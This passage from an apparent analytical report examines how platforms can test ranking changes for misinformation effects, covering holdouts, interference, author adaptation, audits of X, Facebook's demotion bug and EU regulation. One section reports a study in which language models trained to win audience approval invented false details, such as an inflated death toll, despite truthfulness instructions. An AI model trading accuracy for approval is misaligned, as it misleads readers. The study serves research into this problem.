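Testing each launch more carefully isn't practical. A non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.002 points would need about 49 million users in each group, assuming the standard deviation of 4 points used earlier.

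A method that needs a smaller sample is to keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on an older version of the ranking while everyone else gets the new launches. After two years, the team compares the holdout with a random sample of other users. The combined increase of 0.22 points is about 110 times as large as the effect of one launch, so about 4,000 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

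A holdout also measures the combined effects of launches, which separate tests of each change could miss. For example, recommending more posts from strangers might be harmless under the old weights, and giving comments more weight might be harmless in a feed of friends' posts, but the two changes together might promote rumours from strangers.

People in the holdout go two years without any improvements, including better protection against misinformation. The platform could instead start a new holdout every six months and multiply the four results. Each holdout would cover only 25 launches and would have to detect an increase of about 5%, which would take roughly 75,000 users per group.

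If the holdout reveals a problem, the team still has to find out which launches caused it. The team can switch off half of the launches for a new random group, see whether exposure falls, and keep narrowing down the list.

### Effects that reach the control group

Interference occurs when the treatment of some users in an experiment changes what other users see or do. It is common on social media because one person's reshare can appear in their friends' feeds. If a new ranking leads people to reshare more rumours, their friends in the control group will see more rumours too.

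Let d be the increase in a user's exposure to misinformation from being on the new ranking, and s the further increase if all their friends were on it as well. If the platform randomly assigns a share p of users to the new ranking, the average user in either group has a share p of friends on it. Compared with a world without the new ranking, exposure rises by

- d + ps in the treatment group
- ps in the control group

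The difference is d, but a full launch would raise exposure by d + s. The test doesn't measure any of s, even if it includes half of all users. If d is 0.03 points and s is 0.04, the estimated increase would be 0.03, within a margin of 0.05, but the launch would raise exposure by 0.07.

To reduce this error, a team can randomise clusters of users who mostly interact with one another, such as everyone at a university or in a town. If a share q of each user's friends belongs to the same cluster, the difference between treated and untreated clusters is d + qs. When q is 0.7, the difference is 0.058 points, which breaches the margin. The team can also estimate s by running both kinds of test and dividing the gap between their results by q. Here the gap is 0.028, which gives the correct value of 0.04 for s.

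Clusters make a test more expensive because people in the same cluster tend to see similar things. The number of users needed is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between the exposure of two people in the same cluster. With 1,000 people per cluster and a correlation of only 0.01, the test needs 11 times as many users. The 79,000 per group in the earlier example becomes about 870,000, or 870 clusters. A platform might do this for a major change to its objective, but not for every launch.

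Interference can also hide benefits. Facebook planned to put only 3% of the population of its Big Levers experiment into the three test groups. If the levers led those users to reshare fewer rumours, most of the people who saw fewer rumours as a result would have been friends outside the test groups, and the levers would have looked less effective than they were.

### What authors learn to post

Producer adaptation, in which authors change what they post to suit the ranking, is even harder to find with an ordinary test. Suppose a publisher can give a story a careful headline or a misleading one:

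| Views per story | Careful headline | Misleading headline |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the old ranking | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1% of users on the new ranking | 999 | 903 |
| Everyone on the new ranking | 900 | 1,200 |

During the test, careful headlines still do better, so the publisher keeps writing them. After the launch, misleading ones get a third more views. The publisher can respond without understanding the algorithm, by trying both kinds and repeating whatever worked. Even if no publisher changed its habits, those that already preferred misleading headlines would grow at the expense of the rest.

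In a commentary published in November 2026, Clementson argues that engagement ranking is a "selection environment" that teaches people what spreads and gradually changes the information available to everyone. Short experiments can therefore find little persuasion even if ranking seriously damages the supply of information. He is right that those experiments can't rule out such damage, but they would also find little persuasion if ranking were harmless, so his argument needs separate evidence about what people post. The complaints from BuzzFeed and European political parties after Facebook's 2018 change are weak evidence of this kind.

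A holdout doesn't solve the problem, because people in it see posts by authors who have adapted to the new ranking. *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, by squidgetx, describes a similar mistake at a social media company where squidgetx used to work. An internal report claimed that ranking was provably good. The company had turned ranking off for a small group of users for a few weeks, and those users spent less time on the platform, scrolled past more posts and engaged less with meaningful content. But authors had spent years posting for a ranked feed, where they could publish large amounts of mediocre material and let the algorithm pick out the best. Without ranking, users had to scroll through all of it. If the feed had never been ranked, authors might have posted less of it.

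This is one pseudonymous writer's recollection, but the same reasoning applies to the 2020 election experiment. The chronological feed had more content from untrustworthy sources partly because of what people were posting at the time. The experiment can't show what they would have posted if everyone had used a chronological feed. They might have posted less junk, or they might have posted more often to stay near the top.

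To measure adaptation, a platform can randomise authors instead of readers. It applies the new scoring rule to posts by a random group of authors, whoever is reading, and watches what those authors post over the following months. Two details matter:

- Raising the weight on comments raises every score it applies to, so posts by the chosen authors would outrank everyone else's. The team has to rescale their scores so that, as a group, these authors get about as many views as before.
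- Authors compete for the same positions in people's feeds. If a false post by a treated author gains views, other authors lose them, which distorts any comparison of exposure between the groups. The main outcome should therefore be the share of each group's new posts that are false.

Authors also copy one another, so the control group may adapt as well, and the experiment will then understate the effect. Changing the ranking for a whole country would include both authors and readers, but there are few countries to compare and they differ in many other ways.

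Outside these experiments, a platform can track what people post alongside what they see. Let amplification be misinformation's share of views divided by its share of posts. Its share of views is then its share of posts multiplied by its amplification. With invented numbers:

| | Before launch | One month after | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation's share of posts | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.65% |
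| Amplification | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Misinformation's share of views | 1.00% | 1.10% | 1.43% |

Reordering existing posts accounts for the first increase, which a good test before launch would have found. The second, larger increase comes from the supply of posts. Authors may have adapted to the ranking, but an election or a new writing tool could also have increased the supply, so the team would have reason to run an experiment on authors.

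### Language models that learn from an audience

Authors increasingly use language models to help them write. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies what happens when developers train these models to win over an audience. In three separate tasks, the models wrote sales pitches, election messages, and social media posts about news articles.

The experiments used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each article, a model wrote two posts. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 readers with different personalities, who each commented on both posts and chose one. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the posts that most readers preferred. The second, text feedback, did the same and also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Training used 1,024 articles, and testing used another 1,024.

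El and Zou then asked GPT-4o to compare the new posts with the articles and flag disinformation:

| Model | Training | Contests won against the untrained model | Posts with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66% |
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Llama | None | – | 7.78% |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% |
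| Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% |

The abstract highlights Qwen's result with text feedback, in which disinformation rose by 188.6% while engagement rose by 7.5 points. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, but the trained model's post put the toll at 80. The models invented details like this despite instructions to stay truthful.

However, Llama became both more popular and more accurate. Text feedback raised the average disinformation rate across the two models only from 4.72% to 5.16%. The choice of model also mattered more than the training, since Qwen's highest disinformation rate was below Llama's lowest. The election task supports the paper's warning more consistently, because text feedback increased disinformation by about a quarter in both models.

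The study shows that seeking an audience's approval can produce disinformation as a by-product, but it did not involve a ranking algorithm and does not show how often this happens on a real platform. Real people judged only sales pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). It is therefore unclear whether people reading news would notice an invented death toll and penalise it.

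The training required little, which is worrying for a ranking team because a publisher with its own engagement data could do something similar. The publisher's posts would then adapt to a new scoring rule as soon as it retrained the model.

### When demotion stops working

A platform also has to check that its existing protections still work. Facebook's system for demoting posts failed repeatedly between October 2021 and March 2022, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). Engineers first noticed a surge of misinformation. Facebook was supposed to suppress posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false claims, but views of these posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

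The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the problem on 11 March 2022. During the same period, Facebook also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Engineers introduced the bug in 2019, but it had no noticeable effect until October 2021, so a test in 2019 would probably have shown nothing wrong.

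The internal report said that as many as half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential "integrity risks". Joe Osborne, a spokesperson for Meta, confirmed the bug but said it had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics. He also told TechHQ that it affected only a very small number of views, because most posts aren't eligible for demotion, and that other protections such as fact-checking labels kept working. Both accounts could be true, because a fault can affect the system behind half of all views while changing the position of very few posts.

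*Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) draws a broad conclusion from the incident. A narrower one is that Facebook could see misinformation rising but couldn't quickly tell which safeguard had failed. Overall exposure to misinformation is a poor guide to which one failed, because it also changes with the news.

Partial failures are especially hard to recognise. Suppose demotion halves the number of views a post gets, and fails in a fraction f of feed requests. The post then gets

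(1 − f) × 0.5 + f × 1 = 0.5 × (1 + f)

of the views it would get without demotion. A failure in 30% of requests would therefore raise its views by 30%, which could easily pass for a busy week of false stories.

A more direct check is to record two scores for every post that should be demoted, one with the demotion and one without. If the platform means to halve the score, the ratio should always be 0.5, and an alarm can go off within minutes if it isn't. Engineers can also send made-up test posts through the ranking code every hour, without showing them to users.

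These checks confirm that the demotion happened, but not that it reduced exposure. As Facebook found with its highest-scoring posts, halving a post's score may not lower its position in the feed. To measure the effect, a platform can switch the demotion off for a random group of users and compare their exposure with everyone else's. If the difference disappears, the demotion has stopped working. The test deliberately shows some people more misinformation, so the group should be small and the test short.

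### What outsiders found on X

Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in such a large system, but asked how the public would know about them. One way to find out is to ask users to install a browser extension that records their feeds. Three groups of researchers have used this method on X, formerly Twitter, and found side effects that a platform measuring only engagement would have missed.

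Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated every tweet without knowing which feed it came from.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm therefore matched users' preferences less well than the chronological feed did on politics, the subject where misinformation matters most.

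Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger and partisanship. But this also had a side effect, because most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side.

The audit may understate the algorithm's long-term effects. If users had already learned to write angry tweets because the algorithm rewarded them, those tweets would have appeared in the chronological feed too. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they also acknowledge that the algorithm influences which accounts people follow.

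In August 2026, another study looked more closely at replies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recorded the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024. The participants said how important they considered 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and a language model identified the values expressed in posts. The researchers then calculated how well the two matched, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30. The algorithm tended to promote the ones that didn't:

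| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second study found a similar gap between the parties, although the algorithm's match with Republicans' values was slightly positive (0.04).

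Epstein and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop may be responsible. A user argues with a post that offends them, and X's algorithm treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows them more posts like it. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but X had given a predicted reply the same weight as 27 predicted likes. If every other reaction had counted as one like, replies would have accounted for about two-thirds of the total score. A loop like this could keep strengthening after a short test ended.

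The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers had values for only 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies. They also found that popular posts across X matched Republicans' values better, which could explain some of the difference between the parties without any loop. They say future work must test the mechanism causally. The study measured values, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that replies promote misinformation, but it gives another reason to doubt that a reply means someone was glad to see a post.

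404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the finding was "no longer true". He agreed that angry replies had caused people to see more ragebait (posts designed to infuriate them). He said that X started giving predicted replies a 15-fold boost on posts by friends in July 2026, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

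Bier's admission supports the researchers' explanation, since he had access to X's internal data. His claim about the remedy is harder to assess because he gave no data or definition of ragebait. X itself had not formally responded, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. The boost resembles Facebook's 2018 decision to give more points to interactions between close connections, and it could have a similar weakness if friends share rumours.

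The third group ran an experiment. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned the feed, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Several hundred also used a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both feeds:

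| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The chronological feed had more posts from news outlets than from activists, but the algorithmic feed had more than twice as many posts from activists as from news outlets. After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers estimate that the algorithm cut news outlets' share of posts by 58%. Liberal and conservative outlets each lost more than half of their share.

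This is a large loss of exposure for organisations that employ people to check facts. It doesn't measure misinformation, because activists and news outlets can each be right or wrong. An outlet that loses that much of its audience also has less reason to keep posting on X, which would further reduce the supply of news, though the experiment didn't test for that.

It did find another effect that builds up. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow news outlets. Their chronological feeds then contained 28% more posts by conservative activists than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Switching back would not have removed these posts, because people would still have been following the accounts.

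If a platform moved people back to an old ranking, they would still follow accounts they had discovered through the new one, so their exposure may not return to what it was. The platform therefore has to set aside a holdout group, which stays on the old ranking, before it launches a series of changes.

These results have limits. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. X has also changed its algorithm since 2023.

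### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union doesn't leave these checks entirely to volunteers. The strictest rules in its Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act doesn't make false claims illegal, but it treats harm to elections, public debate and public health as systemic risks that these platforms have to manage:

- **Risk assessment.** Article 34 requires platforms to assess such risks every year, including those from their recommendation algorithms. They must also do so before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks.
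- **Audit.** Under Article 37, each platform must pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year.
- **Data access.** Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. Other qualifying researchers are entitled to data that is already public.

A launch that raises misinformation by 0.2% is unlikely to count as critical, so 100 of them could go ahead without any being assessed in advance. The yearly assessment could reveal the combined increase, but only if the platform measured it. The Act doesn't specifically require a holdout, but an auditor could ask a platform without one how it knows what its launches have done.

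Access to public data would help researchers track what people post. To find out what people see, they also need data on exposure, much of which only the platform has. That makes the right to request internal data especially important for studying ranking.

Enforcement has been slow and has mostly concerned other parts of the Act. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) describes the process as taking two years. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) lists the violations as misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to public data. The Commission also noted in its decision that X gives paying subscribers' replies more visibility, but the fine was not for showing people misinformation.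 The Commission didn't publish the decision, which became public only because a US House committee released it in January 2026.

Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that on 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the violations. According to Dawn.fi's *X taipui EU:n ehtoihin sakkojen jälkeen* (2026), X has six months to give qualifying researchers free access to public data and to stop banning approved researchers from collecting it automatically. If X complies, outsiders will find it much easier to follow what people post there.

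Regulators have also begun to examine ranking itself. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation that covers X's recommendation systems and the spread of illegal and harmful content. It was still open in July. In July, MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported that the Commission had found Facebook and Instagram in breach of the Act for addictive features, including personalised recommendations. In November, the EU told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

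The Dutch media regulator doesn't expect platforms to improve voluntarily. It has called for firmer use of the Act and routine measurement of what algorithms do, as described in Joop's *Algoritmes bedreigen democratie, waarschuwt Commissariaat voor de Media*. It also plans to collect reports during 2026 from Dutch news organisations whose posts have become less visible.

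## Side effects of ranking for accuracy and other social values

Any objective that replaces engagement will also leave out some values. Measures against misinformation can reduce how much accurate news people see, and a feed ranked for civility or agreement may contain as many false posts as before.

### News lost along with reshares

An experiment during the 2020 election removed reshares from people's Facebook feeds. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by nearly a third, but left participants knowing less about the news.

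The researchers studied 193,880 US adults who had agreed to take part, according to Iyer. For three months around the election, a randomly chosen control group kept the ordinary feed, while the treatment group saw no reshares from friends, groups or Pages. R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* reports that reshares made up about a quarter of the posts people saw, so removing them was a large change.

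| | Ordinary feed | Feed without reshares |
|---|---|---|
| Content from politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| Content from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Content from moderate sources | 22.6% | 26.2% |
| Daily time on Facebook, compared with the average US user | 73% more | 64% more |

Removing reshares cut time on Facebook by about 5%. It also reduced friends' posts as a share of the feed by 10 percentage points, and posts from groups mostly replaced them. Facebook's 2018 ranking change was supposed to bring friends closer together, so by that standard the drop in friends' posts was a serious side effect.

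Among the study's participants, news knowledge in the treatment group fell by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 47th. When the researchers weighted their data to represent US Facebook users generally, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They also detected no change in polarisation, trust in the media or how accurately people judged factual claims.

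Knowledge probably fell because reshares carry a lot of reliable news. Suppose a feed contains 60 reliable news stories, 30 of them reshares, and 20 posts from untrustworthy sources, 6 of them reshares. Removing all reshares would remove 6 untrustworthy posts but also 30 reliable stories. A penalty aimed only at untrustworthy sources could remove the same 6 posts and keep the reliable stories, but someone would have to label the sources.

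A limit on deep reshares, like the one Facebook's staff proposed in 2019, might keep more of the news than removing all reshares. R Street Institute notes that long viral cascades were rare in the data, so such a limit would leave most reshares alone. The experiment didn't test this limit. It also couldn't show what would happen if Facebook removed reshares for everyone, because participants' friends could still pass posts to one another.

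### Neutral rules with uneven effects

Demoting false posts reduces views most for the people who post the most of them. If one political party's supporters post more falsehoods than the other's, a rule that ignores politics will still demote more of their posts.

Suppose that 2% of party A's posts are false and 8% of party B's. A classifier catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 1% of accurate ones, whoever wrote them:

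| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that are false | 2% | 8% |
| Posts the classifier flags | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Flags that are mistakes | 38% | 13% |

The classifier has the same error rates for both parties, but each party can make an accurate complaint about it. It flags Party B's posts nearly three times as often as Party A's, and its flags on Party A's posts are three times as likely to be wrong.

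*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who shared a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The pro-Trump group still shared more of these links when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites instead of fact-checkers. The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets, which included data from 16 countries.

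The researchers correctly conclude that unequal suspension rates are not evidence of bias, but the rates don't rule out bias either, as Mosleh acknowledges. In the example, if the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of party B's accurate posts instead of 1%, it would flag 9.2% of all B's posts instead of 7.3%. Nobody could detect the bias from the overall rate alone. A platform can look for it by having people from both parties check samples of posts, then comparing how often the classifier wrongly flags each party's accurate posts.

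Replacing professional fact-checkers with ordinary users doesn't remove the imbalance. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 notes that X's users proposed through Community Notes between January 2023 and June 2024. X rates a note as helpful only if people who usually disagree support it. Of the 19,569 notes rated helpful, 13,658 were on posts by Republicans and 5,911 on posts by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Republicans did not outnumber Democrats in a random sample of posts, so the imbalance doesn't simply reflect who uses X. But users choose which posts to write notes about, so the notes aren't a random sample of false posts.

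These studies examined suspensions and notes, not the demotion of posts. Demoting posts based on similar labels would probably have similarly uneven effects. If the platform required both parties to lose equal reach, it would have to tolerate more falsehoods from one party or demote more of the other's accurate posts. Requiring equal error rates instead would avoid this.

### Warnings and scepticism

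Platforms often add warnings or advice as well as changing the ranking. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested whether such messages also make people doubt true claims. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on a mock Facebook page, then asked them to rate the accuracy of true and false claims. Six groups saw different messages about misinformation or biased news, and a control group saw none. The US results, compared with the control group, were:

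| Message | Belief in false claims | Scepticism about true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that emphasises who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| Fact-check that emphasises the claim itself | −0.37 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No significant change | +0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 |
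| The same, with context about how rare it is | −0.27 | +0.13 |

Differences between the paired versions of a fact-check, one emphasising the claim and the other the speaker, were almost never statistically significant, so the results do not establish that fact-checks should emphasise the claim. In Poland, the version emphasising the claim increased scepticism by 0.16, while the version emphasising the speaker had no significant effect. In Hong Kong, none of the messages had a significant effect on either measure.

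Hoes and colleagues worry about scepticism because most people see far more true claims than false ones. If a point of extra doubt about a true claim does as much harm as a point of belief in a false one, the US fact-checks that emphasised the speaker would do more harm than good for anyone who saw more than about 3.3 true claims per false one (0.352/0.106). However, a false belief about a vaccine could easily do more harm than a little extra doubt about several accurate news stories.

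All of the effects had also disappeared in the United States a week later. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cautions that the design of such studies, including their mix of true and false items, may produce scepticism. In an *Author Correction* (2024), Hoes and colleagues disclosed funding from Facebook's owner, Meta, among their competing interests.

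None of these messages changed a ranking. Demotion alone shows users no warning, so it has no obvious way of making them suspicious of everything they read. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no effects on attitudes in their experiment on untrustworthy sources. A platform that demotes and labels posts should test the two separately, because any increase in scepticism could come from the labels.

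### Less hostility and fewer like-minded sources

A platform could also try to improve political discussion without judging whether posts are true. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to change the For You feeds of consenting X users. Whenever a feed loaded, the extension intercepted a batch of 35 posts, including five advertisements. A classifier identified the political posts, and the software rescored and reordered them according to the participant's experimental group.

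The experiment varied exposure to hostility between parties and found an effect on affective polarisation. Neither is a measure of misinformation, and reducing hostility could increase or decrease misinformation. Suppose 100 political posts include 20 hostile ones and 7 false ones. Removing every hostile post lowers the false share from 7% to 5% if 3 of the false posts are hostile, but raises it to 8.75% if none are.

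Ranking for social values could also reduce engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence that demoting posts with anti-democratic attitudes did not measurably reduce engagement. A platform would still need a non-inferiority test to rule out a drop large enough to matter to it.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a 2020 experiment with 23,377 users, in which researchers reduced politically like-minded content and measured outcomes that included misinformation. They demoted everything from friends, groups and Pages that seemed to share a participant's politics, which cut such content by about a third. Participants saw less uncivil language and, according to Iyer, less misinformation. They also saw more content from the other side, but much of the replacement material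 came from sources with no clear leaning.

Several values improved together in this experiment, but it found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims. Users may also have disliked losing posts from friends who shared their politics, which attitude surveys would not show.

### Agreement across political camps

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides approve of. One simple version multiplies the approval rates in two political camps, so that enthusiasm in one can't make up for hostility in the other. With invented numbers:

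| Post | Approval in camp A | Approval in camp B | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on camp B | 60% | 6% | 33% | 3.6% |
| Accurate report of a scandal in camp B | 50% | 4% | 27% | 2.0% |
| Flood warning | 25% | 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Hoax about a miracle cure | 30% | 30% | 30% | 9.0% |

Ranking by the average puts the attack first. Ranking by the product moves the attack down to third and the flood warning up to second, as intended. But it also puts the hoax first, because people in both camps like it, and the accurate report last, because people in camp B don't want to hear it.

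Some evidence suggests that posts like the flood warning are more typical than posts like the hoax. *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) is an interview with the researchers Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer about a workshop with current and former staff of eight platforms. The participants agreed that posts are often of higher quality when a wider variety of people engage with them, and Stray says that leaked Facebook documents support this. But their definition of quality included whether a post was clickbait, inspiring or misinformation, so a ranking could improve average quality without reducing misinformation.

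Community Notes also relies on agreement between people who usually disagree, but they rate whether a note is helpful, which is closer to judging accuracy than liking a post is. The success of this bridging rule for notes is therefore weak evidence that it would work for ranking a feed.

### Letting users choose among basic values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked X users to choose their own objectives from a list based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The theory describes 19 values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation, so pursuing one tends to support the other. Values on opposite sides have conflicting motivations. The circle has four broad regions:

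| Region | Examples | Opposite region |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, tolerance, protecting nature | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, novelty | Conservation |
| Conservation | Tradition, security, obeying rules | Openness to change |

The theory therefore predicts that a feed with more posts about personal success will tend to have fewer about helping others, while promoting caring should also promote tolerance. These are predictions about motives, and a single post can still express two opposing values, as when an entrepreneur boasts about how much money she has given away.

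The researchers had GPT-4o rate how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's score was the weighted sum of its ratings. Accuracy isn't one of the values. Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.5. A false warning about child kidnappers, rated 5 for caring and 6 for security, scores 8. An accurate notice from a clinic, rated 3 for caring and 2 for security, scores 4. The false warning ranks first because it expresses both values more strongly.

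In the first experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds made from posts in their own For You feeds. One was ranked by a value they held strongly and the other by X. They identified the feed ranked by the value in 76% of trials. In the second experiment, 250 people adjusted the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed several. People may find it hard to tell what a complicated mixture of values has done to their feed.

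The people who could adjust all 19 weights produced feeds whose order was almost uncorrelated with X's (an average rank correlation of 0.06). X's feeds had emphasised pleasure and novelty, while the value that increased most in the new feeds was self-transcendence.

Participants also tended to choose compatible values, as Schwartz's theory predicts, but the correlation between the distance separating two values and the product of their weights was only −0.15. The article's printed formula is probably wrong, because it gives neighbouring values a distance of 1 and opposite values a distance of −1, which would make a negative correlation contradict the theory.

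The experiments measured whether people recognised the feeds and how hard the controls were to use, but not misinformation. Each person used the controls in a single session, so we don't know whether people would have kept using these feeds or how authors would have adapted to them.

### Quality signals and engagement over time

Platforms already use signals meant to measure something other than engagement. Stray told Hendrix that YouTube predicts whether people would call a video sensationalistic or authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used scores from professional raters. Platforms also survey users about individual posts and train models to predict the answers, the same way they predict likes.

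YouTube has asked viewers whether a video was misleading, but viewers who believe a false claim will usually say no. Surveys are better at finding posts that people regret seeing than posts that mislead them.

The best evidence about the commercial effect of quality signals comes from a 2019 Facebook experiment, which the company called the Minimum Integrity Holdout. It removed the quality signals, including predictions of clickbait and authoritativeness, from some users' feeds. Stray says that these users ended up using Facebook less. According to Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, quality signals reduce engagement at first and their benefit takes about two years to appear.

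This delay would mislead a team that relied on short tests. Suppose a new quality signal reduces use by 1% at launch, but its effect rises steadily to a 1% increase after four years. A four-week test would show a loss of about 1%, and the platform would take four years to make up the use it lost. A manager with yearly targets might reject the signal even if it would increase total use in the long run.

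Stray and Ravi Iyer want platforms to use more quality signals, and neither gave Hendrix the size of the effect. The holdout also removed many signals at once, so clickbait prediction might account for most of the benefit, while a penalty for misinformation could still reduce engagement permanently. The result does show that a platform shouldn't assume every quality signal is bad for business.

### Who should set the trade-off?

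Platforms now make most of the decisions about how much accurate news or engagement to give up to avoid a false post. They have the data, can run the experiments and must choose the default settings. Defaults matter a great deal because, according to Stray, only 1% or 2% of users change their controls. But platforms also profit from engagement, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge often dominates decisions about what to launch. It did in 2020, when Zuckerberg refused to accept a material loss of "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), Facebook's engagement metric.

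The case for letting users decide is that they want different things. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some people wanted to avoid unreliable content, while others wanted to see the misinformation their families saw so they could discuss it with them. A single ranking penalty on misinformation can't suit both groups. Bluesky already lets people choose among feed algorithms, and Stray expects language models to make controls easier to use by letting people describe what they want.

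User choice works less well when one person's choice harms others. Someone who enjoys health rumours can choose a feed full of them and pass them on to people who didn't choose to see them. Users might also filter out every value they dislike. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual level. For example, if posts about tradition make up between 2% and 15% of most people's feeds, a user could reduce them to 2% but not to zero.

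Regulators can represent people who don't use a platform but are harmed by it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce such harm but lets them choose their own ranking weights. Letting a regulator set the weights could stop companies from putting profit first, but it would also give a government power over which values and political views people see, and a later government might use it to protect itself. Requiring platforms to measure and publish the side effects of their rankings is safer than prescribing a ranking.

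**Deliberative panels** would let a group of ordinary people decide after hearing the evidence. Researchers have proposed similar "digital juries" for governing platforms. A panel couldn't review every launch, but it could answer a general question, such as how many reliable news stories a feed should give up to avoid one false post. Its answer would depend partly on who selected the members and presented the evidence, and a platform could ignore it unless the law or a prior commitment made it binding.

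These approaches can be combined. Users could control values that mainly affect their own experience, such as novelty or tradition, while a panel could set a limit on exposure to misinformation that applies to everyone. The platform would choose weights and penalties to meet that limit, and a regulator would check the platform's measurements.
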